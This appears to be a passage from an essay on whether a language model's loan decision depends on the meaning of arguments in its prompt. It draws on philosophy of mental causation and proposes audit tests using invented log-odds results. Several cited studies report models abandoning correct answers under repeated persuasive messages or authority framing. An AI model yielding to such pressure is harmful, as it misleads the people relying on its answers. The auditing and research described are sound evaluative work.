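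The bank can explain its decision without settling whether Hattangadi and Schoubye are right. A person wrote the sentence about the supply contract and meant something by it, so the prompt contains an argument either way. The bank also gives "approve" a use by lending the money when that word appears. The open question is whether the model's response depends on what the sentence means. Hattangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would matter more if the model wrote the argument itself. On their view, "The contract outlasts the loan, so the risk is low" would then be a string that people can read as an argument, but the model would not have argued anything.

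### Dretske on what meaning can cause

The words in the prompt could mean something and still have their effect for a reason other than their meaning. Fred Dretske's example is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a critical essay on his account, quotes his remark that the meaning of her words is "irrelevant to their having this effect". Nonsense syllables at the same pitch would also have shattered the glass. The imagined model that reacts to the word "secure" is a similar case.

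Dretske wanted to show how meaning could sometimes be relevant to explaining behavior. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates his account with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause, because it starts the process. Someone's wiring the thermostat to the heater is the structuring cause, because it explains why the drop turns on the heating and not, say, the washing machine.

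Dretske thinks that explanations in terms of reasons cite structuring causes. Suppose an internal state C indicates a fact F, meaning that C occurs only if F holds, and a learning process connects C to a movement M for this reason. C then has the function of indicating F, and so it represents F. It can also misrepresent, since a state with a function can malfunction. What C indicated explains why C now causes M, so meaning appears to be part of the causal explanation.

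Training a language model looks rather like this. Suppose a pattern of activations, C, tended to occur when a text described dependable income, and writers of such texts tended to favour lending. Using C would have made the model's predictions more accurate, so training would have adjusted the weights to make C raise the probability of words like "approve". If this happened, the connection between C and what those texts meant helps explain why the model has its current weights.

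However, texts are sometimes false, so C can strictly indicate only that a text describes a firm's income as dependable, not that it is. Millière and Buckner note that next-token prediction seems to give internal states functions that concern language alone, though Mollo and Millière argue that later training for factual accuracy can select for states that represent the world. The training history also may not settle what C was selected for. If "secure" and dependable income nearly always appeared together in training, a state that detected the word would have improved predictions just as much as one that detected the fact. An auditor could distinguish the two only by testing cases where the word appears without dependable income, or dependable income without the word.

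In one of his objections to Dretske, Ludwig imagines someone who came into existence five minutes ago. This person has no history of learning, yet we would readily explain their behaviour by their reasons. Similarly, a model whose weights were random numbers that happened to match the loan model's exactly would respond to contracts in the same way. It would be odd to tell an applicant that only one of these models approved the loan because of the contract.

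Ludwig also points out that a belief doesn't produce one fixed kind of behaviour. Believing that you have insulted me might make me shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Likewise, a state that registers a contract might contribute to "approve", to "refuse" at a fund for firms that no ordinary bank would lend to, or to a sentence in a summary. Dretske could say that learning gives the state a general role rather than linking it to one movement, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, is a better candidate because it adjusts the same weights according to their effects on billions of different outputs. But it works only from text and rewards, so it leaves open Ludwig's question of how a state comes to be about distant things like firms.

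His most serious objection is about the order of events. On Dretske's definition, C represents F only once learning has connected C to behaviour because C indicated F. By then C already causes M, so C's representing F can't explain how it came to do so. The explanation is what C indicated earlier. Similarly, a language model's training history can help to explain why its weights respond as they do, but it doesn't show that the meaning of a state has an effect now.

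*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects instead to the assumption that reasons must be causes. English uses "because" for both the thermostat and a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. Dutch has "doordat", which suits the thermostat, and "aangezien", which suits the duke and suggests someone considering what to do. The essay concludes that the two relations differ. They may, but whichever one the bank means, an applicant who reads "because of your contract" will normally expect that having no contract would have mattered.

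### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that mental causes have no work to do, for instance in *Mind in a Physical World*, published in 1998. His subject was minds and brains. Applied to the loan model, it goes like this:

1. The model registers the contract as a reason to approve only by having certain activations, and there could be no difference in what it registers without some difference in them.
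2. Those activations, together with the weights, are sufficient to produce the log-odds.
3. Registering the contract is not identical to having those particular activations, since other activations or another model could do the same job.
4. An effect doesn't have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in cases like two bullets that hit the heart together.
5. So the activations produce the log-odds, and registering the contract does not.

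Kim took the argument as a reason to doubt claim 3, not as proof that beliefs have no effects. In later work he proposed identifying beliefs, on each occasion, with the physical states that play their causal role. Someone who accepts this can say that registering the contract had an effect because, in this model on this occasion, it was a pattern of activations.

The argument is also a problem for anyone who counts vectors, but not reasons, as causes. An activation is a list of numbers that a computer stores as electrical charges, and different chips can store the same numbers in different ways. If the activations leave no causal role for reasons, the charges seem to leave none for the activations. Kim resisted the claim that only the smallest physical parts have causal powers, and held that a table's mass, for example, has effects of its own. But a number that many arrangements of charge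 could encode looks more like a mental property, as Kim understood them, than like mass. An objector who holds that vectors are real causes needs a reply to claim 4, and that reply may also work for reasons.

On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which McCain used for basing, registering a contract is a cause if changing the prompt so that the model no longer registers it lowers the log-odds. This holds even though the activations change at the same time. Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition required holding other causes fixed, and nobody can change what the model registers without changing the activations in which it registers it. Woodward then amended the definition so that a test need not hold fixed anything that can't stay the same when the proposed cause changes. Although critics may see this as assuming the answer, the stricter rule would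 exclude many ordinary causes, such as the temperature of a gas, which nobody can change without changing the motion of its molecules.

Stephen Yablo replies in his 1992 paper "Mental Causation" that a cause should be proportional to its effect. He imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but it is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. The triangle's being red is the better candidate for the cause. If the trainer had rewarded pecks at scarlet alone, its being scarlet would be the better candidate.

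Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test in a 2009 paper on the exclusion argument. Roughly, X makes the difference to Y if Y would occur with X and would not occur without it. Suppose the bank words the contract argument in ten ways. Each wording produces different activations, but the log-odds of approval stay between 0.8 and 1.2. In ten versions where the contract has lapsed, they lie between −0.6 and −0.2. The model would therefore still have favoured approval if another wording had produced different activations, but it would have favoured refusal if there had been no contract. By this test, the contract rather than the exact activations made the difference to the decision.

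If the ten wordings of the same contract had instead given log-odds anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2, the choice of words would explain the approval better than the contract would. List and Menzies accept that a lower-level cause sometimes excludes a higher-level one in this way. Which explanation is better also depends on what needs explaining. Even when the log-odds barely change with the wording, only the exact activations explain why they were 1.00 and not 1.07.

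Some philosophers object that proportionality tells us which explanation is best, not what caused what. They say the scarlet did make the pigeon peck. This is a fair point about metaphysics, but a bank's letter is an explanation, so it should cite the factor without which the decision would have been different. To defend a description in reasons by this standard, the bank needs to show that the model's choice follows the argument's content across many different wordings.

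### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about such a regularity. A wire joins two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, scientists find that pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green light flash. The amber light never seems to flash.

In jacktlab's retelling, the scientists discover that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits along the wire. They can replay an old string and get the same result, but almost every string they make up produces neither red nor green. They can trace how any given string operates every switch inside box B, but they can't find anything that the strings producing red have in common.

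This happens because each box contains a database of facts about the world and a program for drawing conclusions from them. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send one that is false. Box B translates the sentence into its own code, checks it against its own database, and flashes red for true and green for false. Dennett concludes that the regularity is causal and real, yet nobody could state it without treating the strings as sentences that are true or false.

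The fable is a good answer to the claim that a complete account of the switches leaves nothing to explain. The scientists had such an account for every string and still couldn't say why button *a* produced red. The truth of a sentence doesn't itself operate the light, though, since a false sentence would also produce red if both databases contained the same mistake.

jacktlab extends the fable to language models. If a model learned to predict the lights accurately, the likeliest explanation would be that it had found a way to decode the strings and compare them with what it had stored about the world, since it could hardly have memorised enough cases. The same reasoning, jacktlab argues, makes it likely that models in general have some internal equivalent of meaning. This is plausible for capacities that work across many unfamiliar texts. It shows much less about a single decision, because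 a capable model may still take a shortcut in a particular prompt. If "contains the word 'secure'" predicts the loan model's approvals as well as "states that the firm's income is dependable", there is no regularity that requires talk of meaning. If the approvals follow dependable income through wordings that share no obvious vocabulary, a list of token patterns will miss something that the description in terms of meaning captures.

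### The same objection applied to brains

A loan officer's decision can also, in principle, be explained in terms of neurons, ions and electrical signals. If a complete lower-level description ruled out reasons, the officer would not have decided for reasons either. Few people who object to attributing reasons to models want to accept that.

One might reply, as Moore (2023) does in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, that beliefs are not based on brain processes. He argues that basing holds between mental states, and that the firing of neurons, considered purely as a physical event, has no logical relation to a conclusion. He adds that people can't normally find out which neurons are active by reflecting, and can't revise neural activity directly as they can revise their reasons. He also compares ordinary brain processes with cases where basing clearly fails. In a case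 from George Pappas, a volunteer is working out where a puzzle piece goes when technicians use equipment wired to his brain to induce the belief that it fits in exactly the right place. The volunteer has good reasons for the belief, but Moore concludes that it isn't based on them, because the manipulation caused it.

Moore nevertheless allows that brain processes can realise reasons, meaning that having a reason can consist in being in a certain brain state, as long as the reason has its effect because of its logical relation to the conclusion. If he is right, an approval can't be based on the activations in layer 30 as such, but it could be based on the contract argument, which those activations realise. A description in vectors doesn't rule that out. If he is wrong, and a belief can be based on a brain process as such, then basing doesn't need a separate psychological level, and a description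 in vectors is even less of an obstacle.

Moore's view sets models a higher standard, because he requires reasons that a subject can in principle bring to mind and revise. It would be some evidence of such reasons if a model correctly identified which argument affected its decision and changed the decision when someone withdrew that argument. Moore also needs a reply to Kim, since he wants reasons to have effects because they are reasonable, while neurons do the physical causing. The comparison with brains is limited because having a complete physical description, as even a thermostat does, is no sign that a system has reasons.

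### Different views of having a reason

If a lower-level description leaves open whether a model's decision was based on arguments, philosophers disagree about what would settle it, partly because they disagree about what beliefs are. Dennett contrasts two views in *True Believers*. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter of fact that an observer can guess well or badly. Those he calls interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, so a person's having a belief depends on whether someone with enough evidence would reasonably describe them that way.

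An interpretationist would ask whether treating the loan model as a lender who wants its money back predicts its decisions better than simpler descriptions do. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that because people constantly and successfully describe models as answering questions, they have good grounds for taking this literally, along with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. But a few successful predictions are easy to get. A model that approves every firm with a signed contract looks like a sensible lender until an application mentions that the customer is bankrupt, so only predictions about cases where a sensible lender and a crude rule would disagree count as evidence.

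Representationalists look at a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for representation on which many theories agree. First, a state that represents dependable income must carry information about it, and the system must use that information to produce its output. Second, it must be possible for the state to be wrong, which most theories explain by the state's function. Researchers can test for such errors. If the model wrongly refuses a firm with a sound contract, they can check whether its activations register the contract as lapsed. If they do, and correcting only that part of the activations changes the answer to "approve", the refusal probably came from a misrepresentation.

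On this basis, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models have representations. They are less sure that these amount to beliefs, because a model's answers can change so much from one prompt to another. A claim about a single loan decision may not require beliefs that stay the same across prompts. It requires a representation that the model had and used in that context, and evidence of this would not show that the model continues to regard contracts as good security.

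David Chalmers suggests that researchers set aside whether models have beliefs in the full human sense and look for "generalized propositional attitudes". These are states that relate a system to a proposition as beliefs and desires do, without the other features of human psychology. In the loan case, this would mean finding that the model treats "the firm's income is secure" as likely and "the bank gets its money back" as a goal. A method that identified such states and correctly predicted new decisions from them would provide good evidence. Output probabilities alone are not enough, because the probability of a token differs from confidence in a proposition, as Keeling and Street, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, point out. A probability of 0.73 for "approve" doesn't mean that the model is 73 per cent confident of repayment, or of anything else about the firm.

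Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, approaches reasons through what people do with them. *Making It Explicit* (1994) sets out his inferentialist view, on which asserting something means taking on a commitment. Someone who cites the contract as a reason to lend becomes committed to what follows from it, and others may ask for a justification or point out an inconsistency. On this view, understanding a claim largely means knowing what would support it, what it supports and what it rules out.

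A model can do part of this. After writing that the contract makes the income secure, it might withdraw the claim on learning that the customer is bankrupt, and it might refuse to call the income secure if the contract ends next week. Doing this consistently, across challenges that nobody prepared it for, would count in its favour. It is less clear that anyone can hold the model to its commitments, because a new run may begin without any trace of the earlier conversation, and the model loses nothing by contradicting itself. The bank can be held to what it writes in its letter, so an inferentialist could say that the bank gives the reason and is answerable for it, even if the model's response makes the reason accurate.

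### The model and the character it plays

If the prompt begins "You are a cautious loan officer", it is also unclear whose reasons the bank is describing. Shanahan explains that developers can turn a model that continues text into an assistant by placing a hidden introduction before the user's question, such as one presenting the text as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. The 2023 paper "Role play with large language models", by Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests describing such a system as playing a character. Perhaps the cautious officer has a reason to approve, and the model only continues the officer's lines.

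An actor whose character storms out after an insult leaves the stage to follow the script, so the insult is the character's reason but not the actor's. But nobody has written the loan officer's decision in advance. The model has to produce it from the application, and if it produces what a cautious officer would decide given this contract, the contract has a real effect on the output through that process, even though the model is playing a role. The role helps determine how the contract bears on the decision, just as the aims of the fund that lends to firms other banks reject would.

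It therefore seems best to say that the model, in a context that includes the instruction to be cautious, responds to the contract, while the aim that makes the contract a reason to lend may belong only to the character. An auditor can check whether the response depends on the role by removing the contract from the same application under different roles. If removing it lowers the log-odds by about 1.5 whether the prompt describes a cautious officer, a generous one or no officer, the response probably comes from the weights and would appear in other deployments of the same model. If removing it matters only when the officer is cautious, the explanation has to mention the bank's instruction as well as the contract.

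## Testing whether an argument's content changes the decision

An auditor can test the first three of the four conditions by editing the loan prompt and rerunning the model. One edit is rarely enough, because every edit changes several things at once.

### Measuring the decision

The auditor should keep the question and the answer options the same while editing the argument, because changing either can also affect the answer. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five models on 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion. When the prompt contained no arguments and asked for "YES" or "NO", OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took no side on 57 per cent of the questions. That fell to 33 per cent when the options were "I agree" and "I disagree", and rose to 100 per cent when the prompt stated a view and asked the model to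 confirm it with "YES" or "NO". An auditor who changed the question or the options along with the argument could mistake the effect of the new wording for an effect of the argument.

The auditor also has to decide which output to treat as the decision. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models several persuasive messages in a row. After each message they asked a separate yes/no question and took the answer from the probabilities of the first token. They left this question and its answer out of the conversation so that they couldn't influence later answers. They did not rely on the model's reply to the message, because a model may write that it rejects a message and still choose the answer that the message argued for.

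If the interface gives probabilities and the model answers immediately, a few runs are enough to establish the loan model's 0.73. If the interface gives only words, the auditor has to estimate the probability from the share of approvals over many runs. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the probability and n is the number of runs. With a probability of 0.73 and 50 runs, the standard error is 0.06, so about 95% of estimates would fall between 0.61 and 0.85. The auditor also needs many runs when the model writes a chain of thought first, because the reasoning may differ between runs and the probability of "approve" after one chain applies only to that chain.

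### Removing and replacing the argument

The table gives invented results for the loan prompt. Only the contract argument changes, and the missed payments stay in every version.

| Contract argument in the prompt | Probability of "approve" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "it has a signed three-year supply contract, so its income is secure" | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Removed | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| Replaced, other topic: "it has a signed three-year copier contract, so its printing is secure" | 0.40 | −0.4 |
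| Replaced, same topic: "its income comes from supply work, so its customers are other firms" | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Paraphrased in ten ways | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Reversed: "its three-year supply contract has just been cancelled, so its income is insecure" | 0.23 | −1.2 |
| Moved to after the missed payments | 0.69 | 0.8 |

Removing the argument lowers the log-odds of approval by 1.5, so the sentence made a difference, but its content may not have. Removing it also shortened the prompt and left the missed payments as the only argument. A model that just counted the arguments on each side would also have become less likely to approve.

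The sentence about the copier has about the same length and tone as the original and many of the same words, but it gives the bank no reason to lend. With it in the prompt, the log-odds are −0.4, which is 0.1 higher than with no sentence. So about 0.1 of the 1.5 increase comes from the wording, including the presence of another favourable-sounding sentence, and about 1.4 comes from the content.

This division is accurate only if the replacement is neutral. A copier contract commits the firm to three years of payments, which is a weak reason to refuse. If this lowers the model's log-odds by 0.3, the wording contributes 0.4 and the supply contract's content only 1.1. No sentence is certain to be neutral, so it is better to try five or ten replacements and report the range.

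Wan and colleagues already compared purposeful edits with a control edit in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), which examined why models side with some web pages over others. Almost any edit can change a model's output a little, so they measured how much more a purposeful edit changed it than the control did. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or made a text less convincing. Making the text more relevant to the question made it more convincing, even when the only change was an opening sentence that named the question. That sentence adds no evidence, so a model can respond to whether a text matches the question's topic as well as to how well it supports an answer.

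Cisneros-Velarde's main experiment has the same structure as the copier test. He wrote 132 one-sentence arguments, each supporting one side of a question, and put three to seven of them into each prompt. He then replaced them with arguments from another question. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, and he counted its majority answer as its position. When Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had to answer "YES" or "NO" directly, it took the side the arguments supported on 3 of the 30 questions without seeing any arguments, and on 13 with the arguments listed in a paragraph. With another question's arguments it did so on only 2, so one-sided text alone evidently didn't move it toward that side.

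The majority rule makes these counts coarse, since a rise from 4 to 24 favourable answers out of 50 leaves a model's position unchanged, while a rise from 24 to 26 can change it. The swapped arguments were also about unrelated subjects, so the experiment shows that the arguments had to fit the question, but not that they had to support the answer.

The auditor needs the second replacement in the table to separate the effect of topic from the effect of support in the loan prompt. This replacement is about the firm's income but doesn't indicate whether the income will last, and it gives log-odds of −0.2. So about 0.2 of the 1.4 that comes from content would come from any statement about income, and the remaining 1.2 requires a statement that the income is secure.

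An auditor can also edit parts of the argument, for example by deleting only "so its income is secure", which leaves the fact about the contract but not the inference from it. If the log-odds stayed near 1.0, the decision would not have depended on the bank spelling out the inference. If they fell to −0.4, the words "its income is secure" would have had nearly all the influence on the decision, and a letter that cited the contract would be misleading.

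### Paraphrasing, reversing and moving it

The log-odds stay close to 1.0 across the ten paraphrases. This is informative only if the paraphrases avoid the original's key words, since ten sentences that all contain "secure" can't show that the model would respond to "dependable". Someone should also check that each paraphrase keeps the original's facts. If one changes "signed" to "agreed", lower log-odds might be a reasonable response to a less certain contract.

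A model that ignores an argument will also give the same answer however the argument is paraphrased. Stability under paraphrase is therefore evidence that a decision is based on the argument only if removing or changing the argument affects the decision. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports both kinds of test for an agent that answers questions from documents. The agent responded correctly to 92 per cent of paraphrases, but to only 69 per cent, on average, of edits that changed the meaning.

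*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* gives an example in which the evidence was two sentences, one naming Mara Lin as the founder of a museum and the other giving her birthplace as Bellhaven. After the experimenters deleted the second sentence, a comparison system still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the first, which doesn't mention her birthplace. The agent trained by the new method wrote that the evidence no longer gave the birthplace. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how a model may cite a sentence that its answer can't have depended on.

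Reversing the argument tests whether it has an effect in the right direction. Saying that the contract was cancelled lowers the log-odds to −1.2, compared with −0.5 when there is no contract argument. A model that reacted only to the words "three-year supply contract" would have moved towards approval instead. The original argument's effect is the fall of 1.5 when it is removed. The fall of 2.2 when it is reversed is larger because it also includes the effect of adding a reason to refuse.

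*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) distinguishes between edits that are easy to confuse. One reverses the evidence by replacing every sentence with a conflicting one. Another keeps all the original sentences and adds negated versions of half of them, which leaves the model with a contradiction. If a prompt states that a contract is both signed and cancelled, researchers can infer little from the model's answer about how it treats either fact alone.

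Moving the contract argument after the missed payments lowers the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.8. Nothing about the firm has changed, so the 0.2 drop is an effect of position. With only two arguments, though, moving one also moves the other, so the auditor can't tell whether the contract has less effect in second place or the missed payments have more effect in first place.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) reports the effect of reordering arguments in puzzles that have a provably correct answer. In a simple puzzle, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. The prompt tells the model to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying, so the model should not believe that the train is late. Harder puzzles have up to 15 witnesses, some of whom say that other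 accusers are lying. Shuffling the statements raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 52 to 75 per cent. The model seems to have tended to accept whichever statement came first, which in the unshuffled puzzles was the claim it had to judge.

Accuracy is a poor measure in this experiment because the correct answer was "no" in 91 per cent of the puzzles, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten both scores. On a correlation scale from −100 to 100 that accounts for this imbalance, GPT-4o's score rose from 24 to 32 after shuffling, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 49 to 32. An order that helps one model can therefore hurt another. Newer models may have no trouble with these puzzles.

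An order test also needs a measure of how much the model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave 20 model set-ups the facts of 15 appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed, with an argument for each side, and asked which party should win. When they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model. They compared this with how often each model gave its usual answer when the prompt contained the facts but no arguments, and concluded that order had a substantial effect.

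The comparison supports that conclusion better for some models than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of two reasoning allowances, gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. Two independent runs at that rate can disagree in up to 15 per cent of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Reversing the order changed only 11 per cent of its results, so chance could account for all of those changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with the larger allowance, gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, its runs can disagree by chance in up to about 6 per cent of cases, but reversal changed 18 per cent, so order probably did matter for that model. However, a prompt with two opposing arguments may leave a model closer to an even split than the facts alone would, which would increase chance disagreement. The ideal control is therefore to rerun the same prompt with its arguments in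 the same order.

### When another argument would have been enough

All of these edits can miss an argument's influence when a second argument, such as the parent company's guarantee, would have been enough without the first. Running the prompt with both arguments, with each alone, and with neither reveals that influence. The contract raises the log-odds by 1.5 when the guarantee is absent and has no effect when it is present. Reporting both results is more accurate than reporting their average of 0.75, which doesn't describe either situation. An applicant is also likely to ask whether losing only the contract would have cost the firm the loan, and the separate results show that it would not have. How to divide the credit between the two arguments is a separate problem.

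Single deletions can also overstate the arguments' combined effect. Suppose a model approves only if the firm has both a contract and a guarantee. Removing either argument lowers the log-odds of approval by 1.5, and so does removing both, but adding the two single-deletion effects gives 3.0.

Other information in the context may imply the same fact as a deleted sentence. If the application includes a list of monthly payments from the same customer, the model may still infer that the income is steady after the auditor deletes the sentence about the contract. The auditor therefore has to search the whole context for other evidence of the fact, including anything the model wrote earlier, because a summary of the application in its chain of thought may repeat the point.

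It is useful to test an argument both by adding it to an otherwise bare prompt and by removing it from the full one. Adding it, as both Cisneros-Velarde and Huang and colleagues did, shows what the argument can do when nothing else supports its conclusion. Removing it shows whether it was still needed alongside everything else in the prompt. A claim that an argument affected the decision on an actual loan application needs evidence that removing the argument changes the decision, or an explanation of why another argument masks its effect.

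### Whether better arguments have more effect

None of these tests shows whether the model's response tracks support, the third condition. The auditor can test this by varying the strength of the contract while keeping the sentence almost the same. The contract might last three years, three months or one more week, and the customer might be a large public hospital or a bankrupt retailer. If the log-odds stay near 1.0 for all of these, the model is responding to the existence of a contract, not to its value.

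Few published experiments have such a clear scale of strength. Suttle and Lillis used the identity of the advocate as a substitute. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides of their cases, and the experimenters paired them at random. Each advocate argued for either side equally often, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. Their measure of a judge's persuadability by two advocates is

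p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials. An advocate who wins 75 per cent of the time gives a p₂ of 0.25. Between the strongest and weakest advocates, the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

The judges' decisions clearly depended on the arguments, but an advocate might have won because of better legal points or merely a better style. To test whether the legal points mattered, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of the two a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the actual case. Across all eight pairings of two advocates with four judges, the version with the summary won more often. However, it won only 51 to 68 per cent of the time, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

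This is fair evidence that legal content had some effect. Content may matter more than the small difference suggests, because an advocate without the summary might think of the same arguments. GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if GPT-5.1 had already found most of the good points. A more direct test would have one writer present the same points both well and badly.

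A model can have a low persuadability score for two different reasons. In one version of the main experiment, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning and the much smaller GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had similar average scores, 0.095 and 0.080. Suttle and Lillis then gave each model a single argument against the decision it had reached without arguments. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 17 per cent of cases and GPT-5-nano in 82 per cent. GPT-5.1 seems to have scored low because arguments rarely changed its initial decision, whereas GPT-5-nano seems to have scored low because it could not tell which of two opposing arguments was better, so neither advocate had an advantage. A bank that tested a model like GPT-5-nano only with arguments on both sides might wrongly conclude that it was hard to persuade.

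Researchers can also measure argument quality using questions with known answers, since an argument for a true answer should be more persuasive than one for a false answer. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, in a test called DuET-PD. They first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from 13 professional and academic fields. If an answer was right, they sent the model three messages in favour of a wrong answer, and if it was wrong, they sent three in favour of the right one.

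GPT-4o gave up 51 per cent of its right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave up 97 and 99 per cent. The 34-point gap suggests that GPT-4o distinguished somewhat between good and bad arguments, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed with almost anything. However, GPT-4o was probably less sure of the answers it got wrong, which would make them easier to change whatever the message. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to the same question.

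It is also unclear how much of the change came from arguments, since a bare assertion is already a form of pressure. Every message began by asserting that a particular option was correct, and one of the seven kinds of message contained nothing else. The figures for knowledge questions are averages over all seven kinds, so they measure how models respond to a user who keeps disagreeing, sometimes with reasons.

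Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people instead of with correct answers. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. Their agreement with the real posters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

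People often disagree about the quality of arguments, so agreement this low doesn't show that the models ignored quality. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates' agreement on the same scale was 0.12. The tasks are different, so the similarity between the numbers means little. Still, human judgement of argument quality varies too much to serve as a simple standard.

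Chen and colleagues' findings about what persuaded the models are more useful to an auditor. Replies that shared little vocabulary with the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Models also gave more weight to signs of credibility, such as professional experience or an authoritative source, and less to appeals to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 per cent of people and on average 24 per cent of models, though there were only about 60 such replies.

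These are correlations in replies that were not written for a test. A reply that stays close to the post's vocabulary may also answer its point more directly, so the models could have been responding to genuine relevance. Testing this would require editing the replies to add the post's vocabulary without improving the argument. The second replacement sentence in the loan table does this on a small scale.

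### When irrelevant features also matter

Steging and colleagues also found that models could solve one version of a witness puzzle and fail another with the same structure but different names and statements. They suggest that particular names might trigger a wrong answer, which would be worrying in a court. However, they acknowledge that they didn't check how often a model gives different answers to an identical puzzle, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the result.

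An argument's content may affect a decision even when an irrelevant feature clearly does too. In the invented loan results, content contributes 1.4 and wording 0.1, so the contract and the wording both made a difference. Cisneros-Velarde's swaps showed that Llama 3.3 70B's answers depended on which arguments it read. Its answers also depended on whether the question asked it to respond directly or to confirm a statement, since it always stayed neutral when asked to confirm one with "YES" or "NO".

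People are also sensitive to irrelevant features. In Chen and colleagues' data, longer replies and replies in more assertive language were more likely to change the posters' minds. Longer replies may contain better evidence, but an assertive tone adds none. If any such influence meant that a decision was not based on arguments, very few human decisions would be based on arguments. For example, a loan officer who is slightly more generous after lunch can still approve a loan because of a contract.

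The comparison with people shows only that irrelevant influences don't prevent a decision from being based on arguments. It doesn't show that a given model's decision was based on anything, and it doesn't excuse the influences. A bank may employ a hundred officers with different quirks, but a single model has the same quirk in every application it reads. The quirks are also hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that presenting the persuader as a supervisor made Llama 3.3 70B less resistant to false claims about general knowledge. The share of cases in which it was not misled fell from 45 to 32 per cent. The same framing made Mistral 7B more resistant, and its share rose from 9 to 27 per cent.

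Some features that look irrelevant are weak evidence. A claim about the firm's income is more credible from its accountant than from an anonymous letter, so a model that responds to the source may be behaving sensibly. The auditor has to decide how a feature should affect the decision before counting the model's response to it as a fault.

Another useful check is whether the content has the same effect when an irrelevant feature, such as writing style, changes. Suppose the contract adds 1.4 to the log-odds in a formally written application but only 0.2 in a casually written one. The contract makes a difference in the formal application, but a complete explanation must also mention the style, because the same contract would have added almost nothing to a casual application.

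How often the final answer changes can be a misleading measure of these effects. If the arguments on both sides nearly cancel and leave the log-odds of approval at 0.05, a change in wording that shifts them by 0.1 can turn "approve" into "refuse". At log-odds of 4, removing an argument that adds 1.5 still leaves an approval. Suttle and Lillis chose cases that had divided experienced judges, so many of their models may have been close to an even split. In routine cases, order would probably change the outcome less often, even if it had the same effect on the log-odds.

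### From average effects to one decision

A common mistake is to run each version of the prompt only once, because a difference between two single answers is very weak evidence that the removal had an effect. In the loan example, the probability of approval was 0.73 before the removal and 0.38 after it. A single run of each version would give "approve" and then "refuse" only 45 per cent of the time. It would give "refuse" and then "approve", as if the contract had counted against the firm, 10 per cent of the time. If the removal had no effect and the probability stayed at 0.73, two single runs would still differ 39 per cent of the time.

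Testing a single wording can be just as misleading. The ten valid-contract wordings range from 0.8 to 1.2 and the ten lapsed-contract wordings from −0.6 to −0.2, so an auditor who tested one of each could find that the contract's validity has an effect of anywhere from 1.0 to 1.8. Repeating the test with the same two sentences would only measure one of those differences more precisely, without revealing how much the effect varies with wording.

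An average over many applications can also hide differences between them. Suppose that removing a contract argument lowers the log-odds by 1.4 on average across 100 firms. The drop might be about 1.4 for every firm, or it might be 2.8 for the 50 firms with no guarantee and zero for the rest. In the second case, the average is correct, but a letter that attributed the loan to the contract would be false for a firm with a guarantee.

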